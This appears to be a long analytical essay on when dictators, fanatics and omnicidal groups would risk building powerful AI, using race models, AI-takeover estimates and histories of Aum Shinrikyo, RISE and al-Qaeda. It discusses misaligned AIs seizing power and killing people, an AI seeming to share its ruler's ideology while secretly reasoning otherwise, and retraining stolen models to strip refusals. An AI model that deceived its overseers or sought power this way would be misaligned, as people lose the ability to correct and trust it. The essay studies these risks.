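The anti-technology actor, by contrast, goes on attacking the technology however capable he becomes. Suppose he values a world without advanced AI at 50 and becomes convinced that somebody else is about to launch, so his *b* falls to −90. With the same *s* and *k*, suppression is worth −67 to him, and building an AI that he controlled perfectly is worth only −80.

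Suppression can also make a control-seeking actor slightly more careful. A dictator with *c* = 100, *x* = −100 and *b* = −50 would build at any *q* above 0.25 if his only alternative were to wait. If he could get −43 by suppressing his rivals' AI, he would build only at a *q* above 0.285. The effect is small here because his sabotage probably fails. A dictator with better saboteurs would need a higher *q* before building.

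### Racing to the precipice

The decision model treats *b* as given, but what an actor can expect if he holds back often depends on what his rivals do, and they are reacting to him too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this situation. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster for everybody.

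A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team gains by changing its own safety level alone. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. When nobody knows anything, each team picks a safety level of µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller, where *n* is the number of teams. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

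| µ | Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When µ is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins the race. Halving µ makes the race much more dangerous, because a team can then overtake a more skilled one by skimping on safety. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that situation only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

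In the paper's model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If they do, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the runner-up is close. If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner is likely only when all the teams are weak. This result is less solid than the others, because in the model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to the outcome and finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because rivals who discover that they are far apart in capability compete less.

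### When a rival's victory is worse than disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* limits enmity to values from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues note that it could be higher for teams that hate each other so much that they prefer a disaster to the other's triumph, but they call this "beyond the scope of the current paper". Most later models don't go above 1 either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cap enmity at 1, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, keep it below 1 and call this an "important scope condition". They reason that the leaders of rival states might each rather see the other dominate the world than have both countries annihilated.

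Most states would probably consider defeat by a rival no worse than an AI catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the two as equally bad for simplicity, but acknowledges that states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. Nobody has measured how actors compare these outcomes, though, and a model that caps enmity at the point where the two are equally bad excludes the people who would rather see humanity end than see a rival win.

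The formula for teams that know nothing still works for two teams when enmity is above 1, although Armstrong and colleagues did not apply it to that range. With µ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero up to an enmity of 1. It then rises without a sudden jump, reaching 33 percent at an enmity of 1.5, 50 percent at 2 and 75 percent at 4.

An enmity above 1 does change whether a losing team wants the winner to be careful. Below 1, the team still hopes the winner's AI is safe. At 1.5, it gets a payoff of −0.5 if the winner succeeds and 0 if the winner destroys the world, so it wants the winner to be careless. It would no longer share safety research with its rival, which both sides have reason to do in an ordinary race, and it might sabotage the rival's safeguards.

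The build threshold changes in the same way. Let *c* = 1 and *x* = 0, as in the race model, and suppose that a rival will launch if the actor doesn't, with an 80 percent chance of keeping control. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*), which is also the threshold. It is 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 and falls to 0 at an enmity of 1. At 1.5 it is −0.4, so the actor would launch an AI he was certain to lose control of, just to launch before the rival. The retributive actor who builds at any *q* is in this position. If his rivals are sure to win unless he builds, his values amount to an enmity of 1.5.

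### Whether holding back makes anyone safer

Even an actor with moderate enmity may ignore the danger if he thinks the rival will launch its AI anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe then doesn't affect the choice. Suppose that either side's AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, that a safe one is worth 100 to whoever launches it and nothing to the other side, and that launching reduces the launcher's payoff by 10. A disaster is worth −1,000 to each side, whoever causes it. The side that launches can expect 50 − 500 − 10 = −460. The side that waits can expect −500, because it bears the same risk with no chance of gaining the 100. So it launches, although it expects to be far worse off than if nobody had. Launching would still be better by 40 if a disaster were worth −10,000.

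Tan calls the range of situations in which this happens the "suicide region". Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. If waiting were worth 0, an actor would reject a launch worth −460, and a worse disaster would deter it more strongly.

The cancellation is exact only because both sides' AIs are equally safe. Suppose a dictator with *c* = 100 values a rival's victory at −50 and estimates the rival's chance of control at 0.5. If he values extinction at −100, holding back is worth −75 to him and his build threshold is 0.125. If he values extinction at −1,000, the threshold rises to about 0.43. However bad he considers extinction, the threshold never rises above 0.5, the rival's own chance of control, so fear of extinction can make him about as careful as his rival but no more careful.

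Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They model two states that can each pause or race. They assume that pausing is completely safe, that a racing state's victory carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and that the harm from a catastrophe can be many times the value of winning. Their formulas imply that two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, should both be willing to pause if that harm is at least 1.6 times the value of winning and each trusts the other to pause too. If its rival races, a state should pause only if the harm is at least about 8.9 times the value of winning.

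So the size of the catastrophe matters in this model even against a rival who races, because a state that pauses still has about an 18 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, nobody dies. In Tan's model, waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster. The two papers differ less on rationality than on whether one side's restraint can lower the risk.

Restraint may also lower the risk of catastrophe by changing what rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rivals more likely to do the same. This seems a good argument for restraint between two governments that can talk to each other. It will give little reason to hold back to a dictator who believes his enemies have already decided to destroy him, or to a small group whose restraint no government would notice.

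### Preferences that change

The model assumes that an actor's goal stays the same from the day he starts building until the day he launches. As with Torres's button, a wish that comes from a personal crisis may pass long before he launches. If an omnicidal man had a 70 percent chance each year of still wanting everyone dead, the chance that he still wanted it after five years would be only 17 percent.

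States and groups are made up of people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this about governments, where a ruling party may have an election to win, for example. A dictator facing ruin may be willing to risk an AI catastrophe, but he needs engineers to carry out the order, and they may refuse because they might still live comfortably after a revolution. Some people also refuse to trade certain values for anything else, so numerical payoffs don't describe their preferences well.

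### Mistaken beliefs

An actor decides based on his own estimate of *q*. A secure dictator whose frightened engineers tell him that his chance of control is 80 percent will launch, because he expects a result worth 60 and currently has 50. If the true chance is 50 percent, the launch is worth 0, which is far worse by his own standards than keeping what he had.

When there are many actors, at least one is likely to make that mistake. Suppose ten secure dictators would each have a 60 percent chance of controlling the AI, so none of them should build it. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging those odds as more than 75 percent, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 65 percent.

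The true risk is very hard to know. The 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues use comes partly from surveys of AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. Experts disagree so widely that an actor who wants to launch can easily find one who will tell him it is safe enough.

Confidence in their own precautions can make even well-meaning people dangerous. In Tan's model, an actor who thinks his AI is safer than his rival's has an extra incentive to launch first, equal to the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference in its probability. If he rates that harm at 1,000 and thinks his AI is ten percentage points less likely to cause a disaster, the extra incentive is 100. This incentive grows the more he fears a catastrophe. Tan calls this the saviour's trap and sees signs of it in leaders of AI companies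 who say they have to be at the frontier because others would be less careful.

Actors can be just as wrong about *b*. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Teller's colleagues showed this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The United States pressed ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

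Better safety technology raises *q*, which can increase the overall risk. A secure dictator with a 70 percent chance of control does not launch, so he poses no risk. If new research raises his chance to 80 percent, he launches, and everyone faces a 20 percent risk of extinction. Stafford and colleagues found the same effect in a preliminary version of their race model. In one low-enmity example, both sides always used the most powerful version of a technology if it had less than about a 17 percent chance of causing disaster at each attempt. At a slightly higher risk, the side that was behind held off, and the overall danger fell. Past a certain point, further improvements in safety did reduce the total risk. This is a reason to worry about partly solved safety problems, but it hardly shows that the world would be better off with worse safety research.

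### A launch that does not decide everything

Most of these calculations assume a single launch, after which somebody rules the world permanently or everyone is dead. Real development happens in steps, and an actor can often wait. For the secure dictator with an 80 percent chance of control, launching now is worth 60. If another year of research would raise that chance to 95 percent, with a 10 percent risk that he falls from power first, an outcome worth −100 to him, then waiting is worth 71. He would therefore wait, even though his chance of control is already above his build threshold.

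*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two competing firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. It describes a pattern in which the firm that is behind always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A firm can benefit from pausing because it wants to stay in business and earn profits, but a ruler who expects to be dead within a month gains nothing from it.

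The actor that launches first may also gain much less than total power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a slightly better AI may not defeat a slightly worse one, and that a state that falls behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If victory is worth 60 to the secure dictator instead of 100, his build threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.94.

They also point out that the risk does not end with the first success, because a later and more powerful system can go wrong. A dictator who has a 95 percent chance of controlling each new system has a 77 percent chance of controlling five in a row, which is just high enough for him to accept the risk. For six, the chance falls below 74 percent, which is too low, so he should not start if he expects to build that many. Someone who considers only the next launch could exceed his own limit without noticing.

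### Uncontrolled AI that leaves survivors

The value *x* stands for extinction, but an uncontrolled AI might leave some people alive. To allow for this, one can replace *x* with an average of the values of extinction and survival, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the secure dictator thinks he has an even chance of surviving under an uncontrolled AI, and values survival without power at 0. His average is then −50 instead of −100, and his threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.67, so he would accept a greater risk of losing control.

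The omnicidal actor becomes more cautious. If he thinks an uncontrolled AI has only a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, and he values a world of miserable survivors at −50, losing control is worth −5 to him. That is worse than holding back, so he now has a build threshold, though a very low one of about 5 percent. The threshold would be higher if he were surer that people would survive or minded their survival more.

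## Why some hostile actors need an AI they can control

A dictator who loses control of a powerful AI probably loses his country with it. If he understands this, his own ambition should make him careful. The argument has four premises:

1. The actor wants a particular kind of world.
2. That world contains living people, as subjects or as victims.
3. An uncontrolled AI would probably not bring it about.
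4. The actor knows this.

He therefore has a reason to avoid AI accidents, though it may not be decisive, because an actor with little left to lose can have a build threshold close to zero. The argument applies to control-seeking and retributive actors, but its second premise is false for an omnicidal actor, who wants nobody left alive.

### A hell as hard to build as a utopia

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, supported the third premise with an argument about information in his late 2022 essay *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*. He treats alignment as writing preferences into an AI bit by bit. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 20 bits can pick out one option from about a million. "Build us our perfect world" would take many thousands of bits, because the AI would have to know in detail what is good for people. "Build us a hell"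 would take about as many, because the AI would need the same knowledge to do the opposite.

Developers with poor alignment tools end up with an AI whose preferences are more or less random, and Ruthenis expects it to kill everyone quickly. Developers with very good tools can build either a utopia or a hell. An AI that torments people by mistake requires tools good enough to describe human welfare but bad enough to make the AI reduce it instead of increasing it, and he thinks that range is very narrow. Weak alignment methods therefore rule out hell as well as utopia, so a dictator who wants his enemies tortured forever needs the same breakthrough as a doctor who wants everyone to be healthy.

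It is doubtful that a hell is as hard to specify as a utopia. A utopia can fail because it lacks one important thing, such as freedom or friendship, but constant pain is enough to make a hell, even if whoever inflicts it doesn't understand those things. A crude hell might take far fewer bits to specify, which would leave a period when a sadist could get what he wanted and nobody else could. A retributive actor is harder to satisfy because he wants the right people to suffer forever while he and his friends live well, and that is nearly as hard to specify as a utopia.

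A commenter on the essay objected that an AI trained on human writing might pick up fairly decent values before anyone knew how to give it a goal of their choosing. Ruthenis replied that this idea had about a 10 percent chance at best, even according to the post that introduced it.

### Who has to be alive

Another commenter doubted that fanatics want any definite world. The Taliban, for instance, want unbelievers to be punished but also want them to convert. Ruthenis answered that an obedient AI would carry out even an incoherent order the way its owner imagined it, rather than send it back for revision. The conflict between these goals does little to weaken the argument that such actors would avoid AI catastrophe, since unbelievers must be alive to convert or suffer.

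The second premise may weaken for rulers as AI improves. A dictator today needs farmers, soldiers and tax collectors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose much of their influence over the economy and the state. A ruler whose machines grew his food and guarded his palace could let his subjects die without any practical loss. He would still need to survive, and he might still want people to obey him.

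Some retributive actors may not need living victims. Someone who is certain that God sends unbelievers to hell could see human extinction as a quick way to get them there. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions interviews with failed suicide bombers, which suggest that many of them believe quite literally in heaven and hell. Such a person would have no reason to fear an uncontrolled AI that killed everyone, but an atheist with the same hatreds would, because he doesn't believe anyone will punish his victims after they die.

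### What an uncontrolled AI would leave behind

Safety researchers disagree about how many people an AI takeover would kill. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a guess of about 25 percent for human extinction if misaligned AIs seize power, and expects about half of the people now alive to die. Redwood is an AI safety organisation, and its notes divide the extinction risk by cause:

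- Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points. AIs that wanted energy and materials might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart.
- The takeover itself accounts for about 5, since killing people could make it easier to win or to keep power.
- AIs that actively want people dead account for about 4.

The total is no higher because keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. Even a faint wish to spare people could therefore be enough, and the chance that the AIs would have at least a faint wish is about 85 percent, according to the notes. The wish might come from training, or from a deal with another powerful party that cares about humans, such as an alien civilisation. AIs with such a wish might still fail to act on it if they were impatient or competing with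 each other.

One commenter put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He argued that training that left an AI with real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. Redwood Research argues in its notes that all-powerful AIs with no reason to spare humans would kill everyone, so his figure implies a chance of extinction of roughly 85 percent or more. Both estimates are guesses, and Redwood Research calls its notes low-effort and very speculative.

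The dispute makes little difference to a dictator. If AIs hold all the power, he rules nobody, whether he is dead or living in a shelter. This outcome doesn't serve the retributive actor either, because his enemies may be in the shelter with him.

The chance of extinction matters a lot to the omnicidal actor, who becomes more cautious if he expects survivors. On the values used for him earlier, and with Redwood's 25 percent chance of extinction, he would build the AI only if he had at least about an 11 percent chance of controlling it. He would need no control at all if the chance of extinction were 85 percent, as the commenter's figure implies.

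### Hell by accident

An uncontrolled AI might also cause the suffering that a retributive actor wants. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik gives one example of a near miss in alignment, which he calls SignFlip. An AI contains a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign and it tries to minimise them. He hopes this is unrealistic, but people do make such mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked about a fraudulent email, meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

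In Tomasik's other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it gets happiness slightly wrong and creates vast numbers of minds with depression or schizophrenia. Each region of space would contain much less suffering than after a sign flip, because the AI would not be trying to cause any.

Tomasik argues that the near-miss risk is almost zero without any alignment research, because the AI's goals then have nothing to do with human welfare. The risk peaks somewhere between that point and complete success, where it falls to zero. Ruthenis also places the danger in the middle but dismisses it as vanishingly unlikely. Tomasik points out that even a tiny probability could matter. If the future would otherwise contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, a sign flip with a chance of more than one in a million would add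 more expected suffering than the future would otherwise contain.

Even so, Tomasik is not sure that near misses are worse overall than other failures. An AI that almost shared human values might avoid causing the worst agony, while an indifferent one might simulate people in unbearable pain if that helped with some calculation.

A retributive actor could hardly count on any of this. A sign flip in someone else's benevolent AI would make it torment him along with his enemies. In his own AI, the same error would turn an order to maximise their pain into one to minimise it, and the simplest way to do that might be to kill them. The strongest example of an accident that would suit him comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which describes a partly aligned AI that is extremely eager to please the religious fanatic it serves. It might build a heaven and a hell he never asked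 for, to make his scriptures come true. But an AI that served his beliefs so thoroughly would already be fairly well aligned with him.

### What the actor knows

The fourth premise is the weakest, because some actors will never have heard that an AI might disobey its owner, and others will have heard this but assume that their own AI will obey them.

Fanatics seem especially prone to overconfidence. When the Islamic State set out to conquer Iraq and Syria in 2014, it had perhaps $2 billion and tens of thousands of fighters. Its opponents had the support of the United States, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars on its military. The fanaticism essay attributes much of this optimism to the belief that God or history is on one's side. A movement that expected to win that war could easily expect to keep its AI under control.

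The AI might encourage a ruler's mistaken belief that he controls it. If he insists that it share his doctrine, he is training it to tell him what he wants to hear, including that it is under control. The essay suggests that such AIs could appear to share their users' ideology while secretly reasoning from evidence. In that case, the ruler would already have lost some control without knowing it.

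Even an actor who understands the danger may be too hurried to guard against it. Many fanatical dictators, including Hitler and Mao, were impatient despite their talk of the distant future, and wartime urgency can push organisations into risks they would otherwise refuse. Ruthenis doubts that leaders in an AI race would weigh the odds carefully. He expects them to classify safety research so that their enemies can't use it, which would make accidents more likely on every side.

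### Keeping quiet about the prize

Hostile actors who are warned about AI accidents could become more careful, but they might also learn what they would gain by solving the problem. For this reason, Ruthenis thinks knowledge of AI risk should be limited. He defines an accurate understanding of the risk as three ideas together: an AI can have any goal, intelligence confers enormous power, and human preferences are complicated. Anyone who grasps all three will ask whose preferences the AI will serve, and may decide it should serve their own.

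He would tell politicians and the public only that more capable AI is dangerous, which he thinks could be enough to slow development. Selected people, such as the heads of the major AI laboratories, could hear the rest. He believes that imposing most people's preferences on the universe forever would be worse than extinction. He therefore thinks the decision should fall to a small group of altruists who know philosophy well, probably from the community around LessWrong, though he admits that this makes him feel like a supervillain.

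Ruthenis defended the proposal by arguing that the struggle to get and keep power corrupts people, rather than power itself, and that his group would have to use its power only once. A commenter replied that "I wouldn't abuse power" is a lie people evolved to believe until they are in a position to abuse it. Another argued that the task is to prevent any moment of total control, no matter who would hold it. Ruthenis thought such moments might be hard to avoid, and asked what would stop power-hungry people from capturing a slower, shared process.

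That is a fair question, but it applies equally to his small group, which he concedes is as vulnerable to power-seekers as any other. His proposal would also deny billions of people a say in their own future on the grounds that their wishes are monstrous. The hell survey gives little support for that claim, since even in the most retributive countries, no more than a quarter of respondents consistently wanted to create a hell.

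The secrecy would probably fail too. One commenter expected governments and armed forces to notice AI's power and take over the leading projects, in which case it would be better if officials had already thought about alignment. Even a partial warning that an AI may not do what its owner wants lets listeners work out what an AI without that defect would do for them. People also now discuss the matter openly, as the essay on fanaticism does at great length.

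### How better alignment removes the restraint

Better intent alignment makes accidents less likely, but it also removes a reason for caution, as with the secure dictator who launches once his odds improve. For a retributive actor, it changes which catastrophe is likely. If he launches with a 50 percent chance of keeping control, the world faces a 50 percent chance of extinction and a 50 percent chance of the hell he wants. If his chance of keeping control is 95 percent, the chance of extinction is 5 percent and the chance of hell is 95 percent.

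Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse, but they say it isn't logically necessary. If an AI served the interests of every being that matters morally, nobody could use it against the rest. They fear that current alignment methods make misuse easier, because the same techniques can align an AI with anyone. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a way of training a model to follow written principles, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

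Partial alignment could bring both dangers at once if an AI carried out one catastrophic order and then stopped obeying. How much control an actor needs depends on his goal. An omnicidal actor might need the AI to obey only one order. A dictator needs what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals change along with his. An AI that served only the wishes he had when it was launched could oppose him once he changed his mind.

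*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* claims that the worst futures may come from fanatics who misuse intent-aligned AI rather than from misaligned AI. According to the essay, building an AI to do what its owner would want if he knew more and had thought longer probably would not prevent this. In its example, the leader of a theocratic state obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of having people tortured and executed. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI designed to serve his interests might spare him that pain and reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead.

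A related question is whether a takeover by a human would be worse than one by an AI. Davidson (2025) leans towards yes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that developers train AIs to be kind, whereas evolution often rewarded cruelty. But a human who seizes power probably has an unusually dark personality, and if an AI seizes power, its training must have gone wrong somewhere. Davidson thinks the training might have failed to make the AI accept human control, while its other values could have turned out fairly well. He also thinks humans are more likely to act from sadism or revenge.

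Davidson offers his conclusion as a rough note, and some of his own points count against it. He extrapolates from how well existing chatbots behave, but expects future systems to learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. A human who already ruled the world would also have less to gain from mistreating people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had already considered the question and judged that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

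Whether a human ruler would be better than an uncontrolled AI surely depends on the human. Most people like happiness and friendship, and a ruler who shared those tastes might well be better than an AI with alien goals. A retributive actor would be worse than an indifferent AI, since the AI might let the people he wants to punish die.

### How such an actor could come to direct an AI

An actor who needs a controlled AI has to build one or get hold of one. Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, sets out the possible routes for someone who values punishment, conflict, destruction or death for its own sake:

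- He runs his own laboratory, with or without work stolen from the leading developer, and launches an AI that no rival AI immediately overpowers.
- He directs the leading developer's AI from a position of authority, as an important employee or as an official with power over the company.
- He takes control of that AI from outside, without authorisation.
- His preferences are not quite catastrophic in themselves, but they become so on the way into the AI. It might extrapolate them into something crueller or misinterpret them. Or he might deliberately reverse the goals of an AI that cared about people's welfare.

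Buhler does not estimate how likely any of these routes is. His list groups people who want death with people who want punishment, but the routes do not suit both equally. A retributive actor who starts his own laboratory has to solve alignment himself and survive his failures. If he is patient, he would do better to let a careful developer solve it and then try to take control of the resulting AI. The case for avoidance is therefore a reason to expect such actors to attempt theft and infiltration more than reckless building. There is a precedent in the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite strong security.

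Taking over a laboratory's AI from the inside may be difficult. In the discussion under his essay, Ruthenis guessed that about a dozen people would have to work on the AI's goals at different stages, and that many more could check the work. A lone employee would have to sneak his own goals past all of these people. The same checks would protect a dictator who owned the laboratory from any engineer who tried to give the AI kinder goals.

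### An AI that refuses

Developers could also train an AI to refuse to pursue such aims, no matter who gives the order. The fanaticism essay calls this principles-based alignment, because the AI follows values or rules instead of a particular person's wishes. It cites a proposal from researchers at Forethought, where Davidson works, for rules that would stop an AI from helping with a coup even if company executives or government officials asked.

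This would help against an employee, an official or an intruder who could give the AI orders but not change it. It would not stop an actor with his own laboratory, who can choose the principles himself. If he chose *Mein Kampf*, the result would again be a disaster, according to the essay. Someone who stole the AI could try to retrain it, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that a small amount of further training can override the behaviour that developers instil in current models.

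Refusal training could still make a thief more cautious. A stolen AI that obeyed anyone would come with the developer's solution to the control problem. But if the AI refused to torture people, the thief would have to change its goals himself, and he could not be sure that the change had worked on a system far more intelligent than he was. He would then face much the same risk of an accident as if he had built the AI himself.

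## What groups that sought mass destruction have done

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of the 1980s and 1990s, tried to hasten the end of the world and expected its own members to survive it. Yet it was remarkably careless with things that could have wiped out its own side, which is not what we would expect if the case for avoidance is right.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the most detailed study of the cult's weapons, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). It drew on interviews with former leaders and letters from them, some written or given on death row. Bleek, who says he worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Apparently nobody had previously questioned the leaders in detail about their biological weapons, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical ones that had killed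 people. Much of the account therefore depends on what prisoners remembered many years later.

### From yoga to Armageddon

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. As early as 1985 he predicted an apocalypse and told his followers that they could help avert it. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive. Finally he decided that the cult should speed it up by attacking people.

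Bleek traces the last step in Aum's turn to mass destruction to Japan's 1990 parliamentary election. Aum spent millions of dollars on its campaign but won very few votes, and Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon. This fits Petersen and colleagues' argument that a need for chaos arises from lost status, though it is only one case.

Asahara taught that killing people who opposed Aum saved their souls, because it stopped them from doing more evil and let them be reborn. A group that believes this has less reason to fear a catastrophe than one that thinks death is final, even if its members hope to survive.

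By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It attracted people who found their lives empty, including some with scientific training. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

Only about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks and murders. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing their purpose. Aum's example suggests that a small core can use the labour of people who don't share its goal, contrary to Kallenborn and Ackerman's reassuring idea that nearly everyone in an omnicidal group would have to share it.

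The core formed gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult, members killed him. Later, in 1989, they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. By then the people involved could hardly leave, since they were all guilty of serious crimes. Bleek thinks each step also made the next one easier.

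### Weapons that failed and one that worked

Aum's leaders chose weapons partly because they found them exciting. They were interested in plasma guns that would turn bodies into atoms, and in mirrors several miles wide that would reflect sunlight from space. Several members went to an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings about machines that cause earthquakes. The cult also bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb.

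Its biological programme was more realistic but still failed. Between 1990 and 1993 members repeatedly released what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but they are not known to have made anyone ill. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that they never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even if they had, he thinks they would probably have failed at a later stage. Asahara instead decided that the United States had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

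The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig explaining that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. A sarin attack in Matsumoto killed at least seven people in 1994. On 20 March 1995, cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital care. Fox News later reported 13 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

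In these attacks, the cult used its only effective weapon to deal with its legal troubles, though it had spent years preparing for Armageddon. In Matsumoto it was trying to kill judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the cult. The Tokyo court that sentenced Asahara to death in 2004 found that he had ordered the subway attack to disrupt a police raid he expected. According to Olson, the raids came anyway, within 48 hours.

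Police missed earlier chances to stop Aum. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from one of its buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. CNAS reported that Danzig compared the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, because most will fail but nobody can tell in advance which will succeed.

The cult's accidents are most relevant to the argument that hostile actors would avoid AI catastrophe. Several members inhaled what they believed was anthrax, and another nearly drowned after slipping into a tank meant to produce botulinum toxin. They did not fall ill because the products were harmless. Danzig and colleagues found that accidents did not deter the group from continuing.

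Asahara's followers expected to outlive the apocalypse, yet they took risks that could have killed them if their weapons had been more effective. They might have been more careful with a powerful AI, because a laboratory accident kills a few members and the others can carry on, whereas an uncontrolled AI could kill the whole cult at once. But they released material without good evidence that it was what they thought it was, and a group that doesn't check whether its weapons work is unlikely to carefully estimate its chance of controlling an AI.

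### A plan that shrank

RISE had a more extreme goal than Aum and far fewer resources. Its founders were two college students in Chicago, aged 18 and 19. According to W. Seth Carus, a historian of bioterrorism who reconstructed the case for the book *Toxic Terror* (2000), they first planned to kill humanity with diseases and repopulate the Earth with people they had immunised. They then narrowed their target to the states around Chicago, and finally to the city's water supply.

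In January 1972 two RISE recruits went to the authorities, and the plot collapsed before anyone was hurt. The founders fled to Cuba. Recruits had helped RISE but also exposed it, which supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's view that such groups are hard to form. Aum kept its members from informing on it for years by killing or frightening those who wanted to leave.

The change of plan also shows that a group's attacks can be a misleading guide to what it wants. The founders had scaled back their aims to fit their means, so somebody who saw only the plot against the water supply would have taken them for ordinary terrorists with a grudge against Chicago. They might have expanded their aims again if somebody had given them better means.

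### Jihadist groups

Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had far more fighters and money than RISE, and they wanted to rule Muslim lands rather than wipe out humanity. When *Time* asked Osama bin Laden about nuclear and chemical arms in late 1998, he said that acquiring weapons to defend Muslims was a religious duty. Al-Qaeda ran a small anthrax project and crude chemical experiments in Afghanistan until the American invasion of 2001 ended both. Bin Laden also met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the 11 September attacks.

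Analysts disagree about how significant al-Qaeda's effort was. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who tracked the programme, argued in 2010 that al-Qaeda's leaders had pursued unconventional weapons patiently and seriously. Sceptics point out that they achieved very little, and that al-Qaeda did its worst damage with hijacked aircraft and conventional bombs. The group seems to have regarded unconventional weapons as one option among several, whereas Asahara was obsessed with them.

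One episode fits either view. George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time, wrote in his memoir that al-Qaeda's deputy leader called off a chemical attack on the New York subway in 2003 because he wanted "something better". The deputy may have been planning a larger attack, or he may have doubted that a small chemical device would impress anyone after the September 11 attacks.

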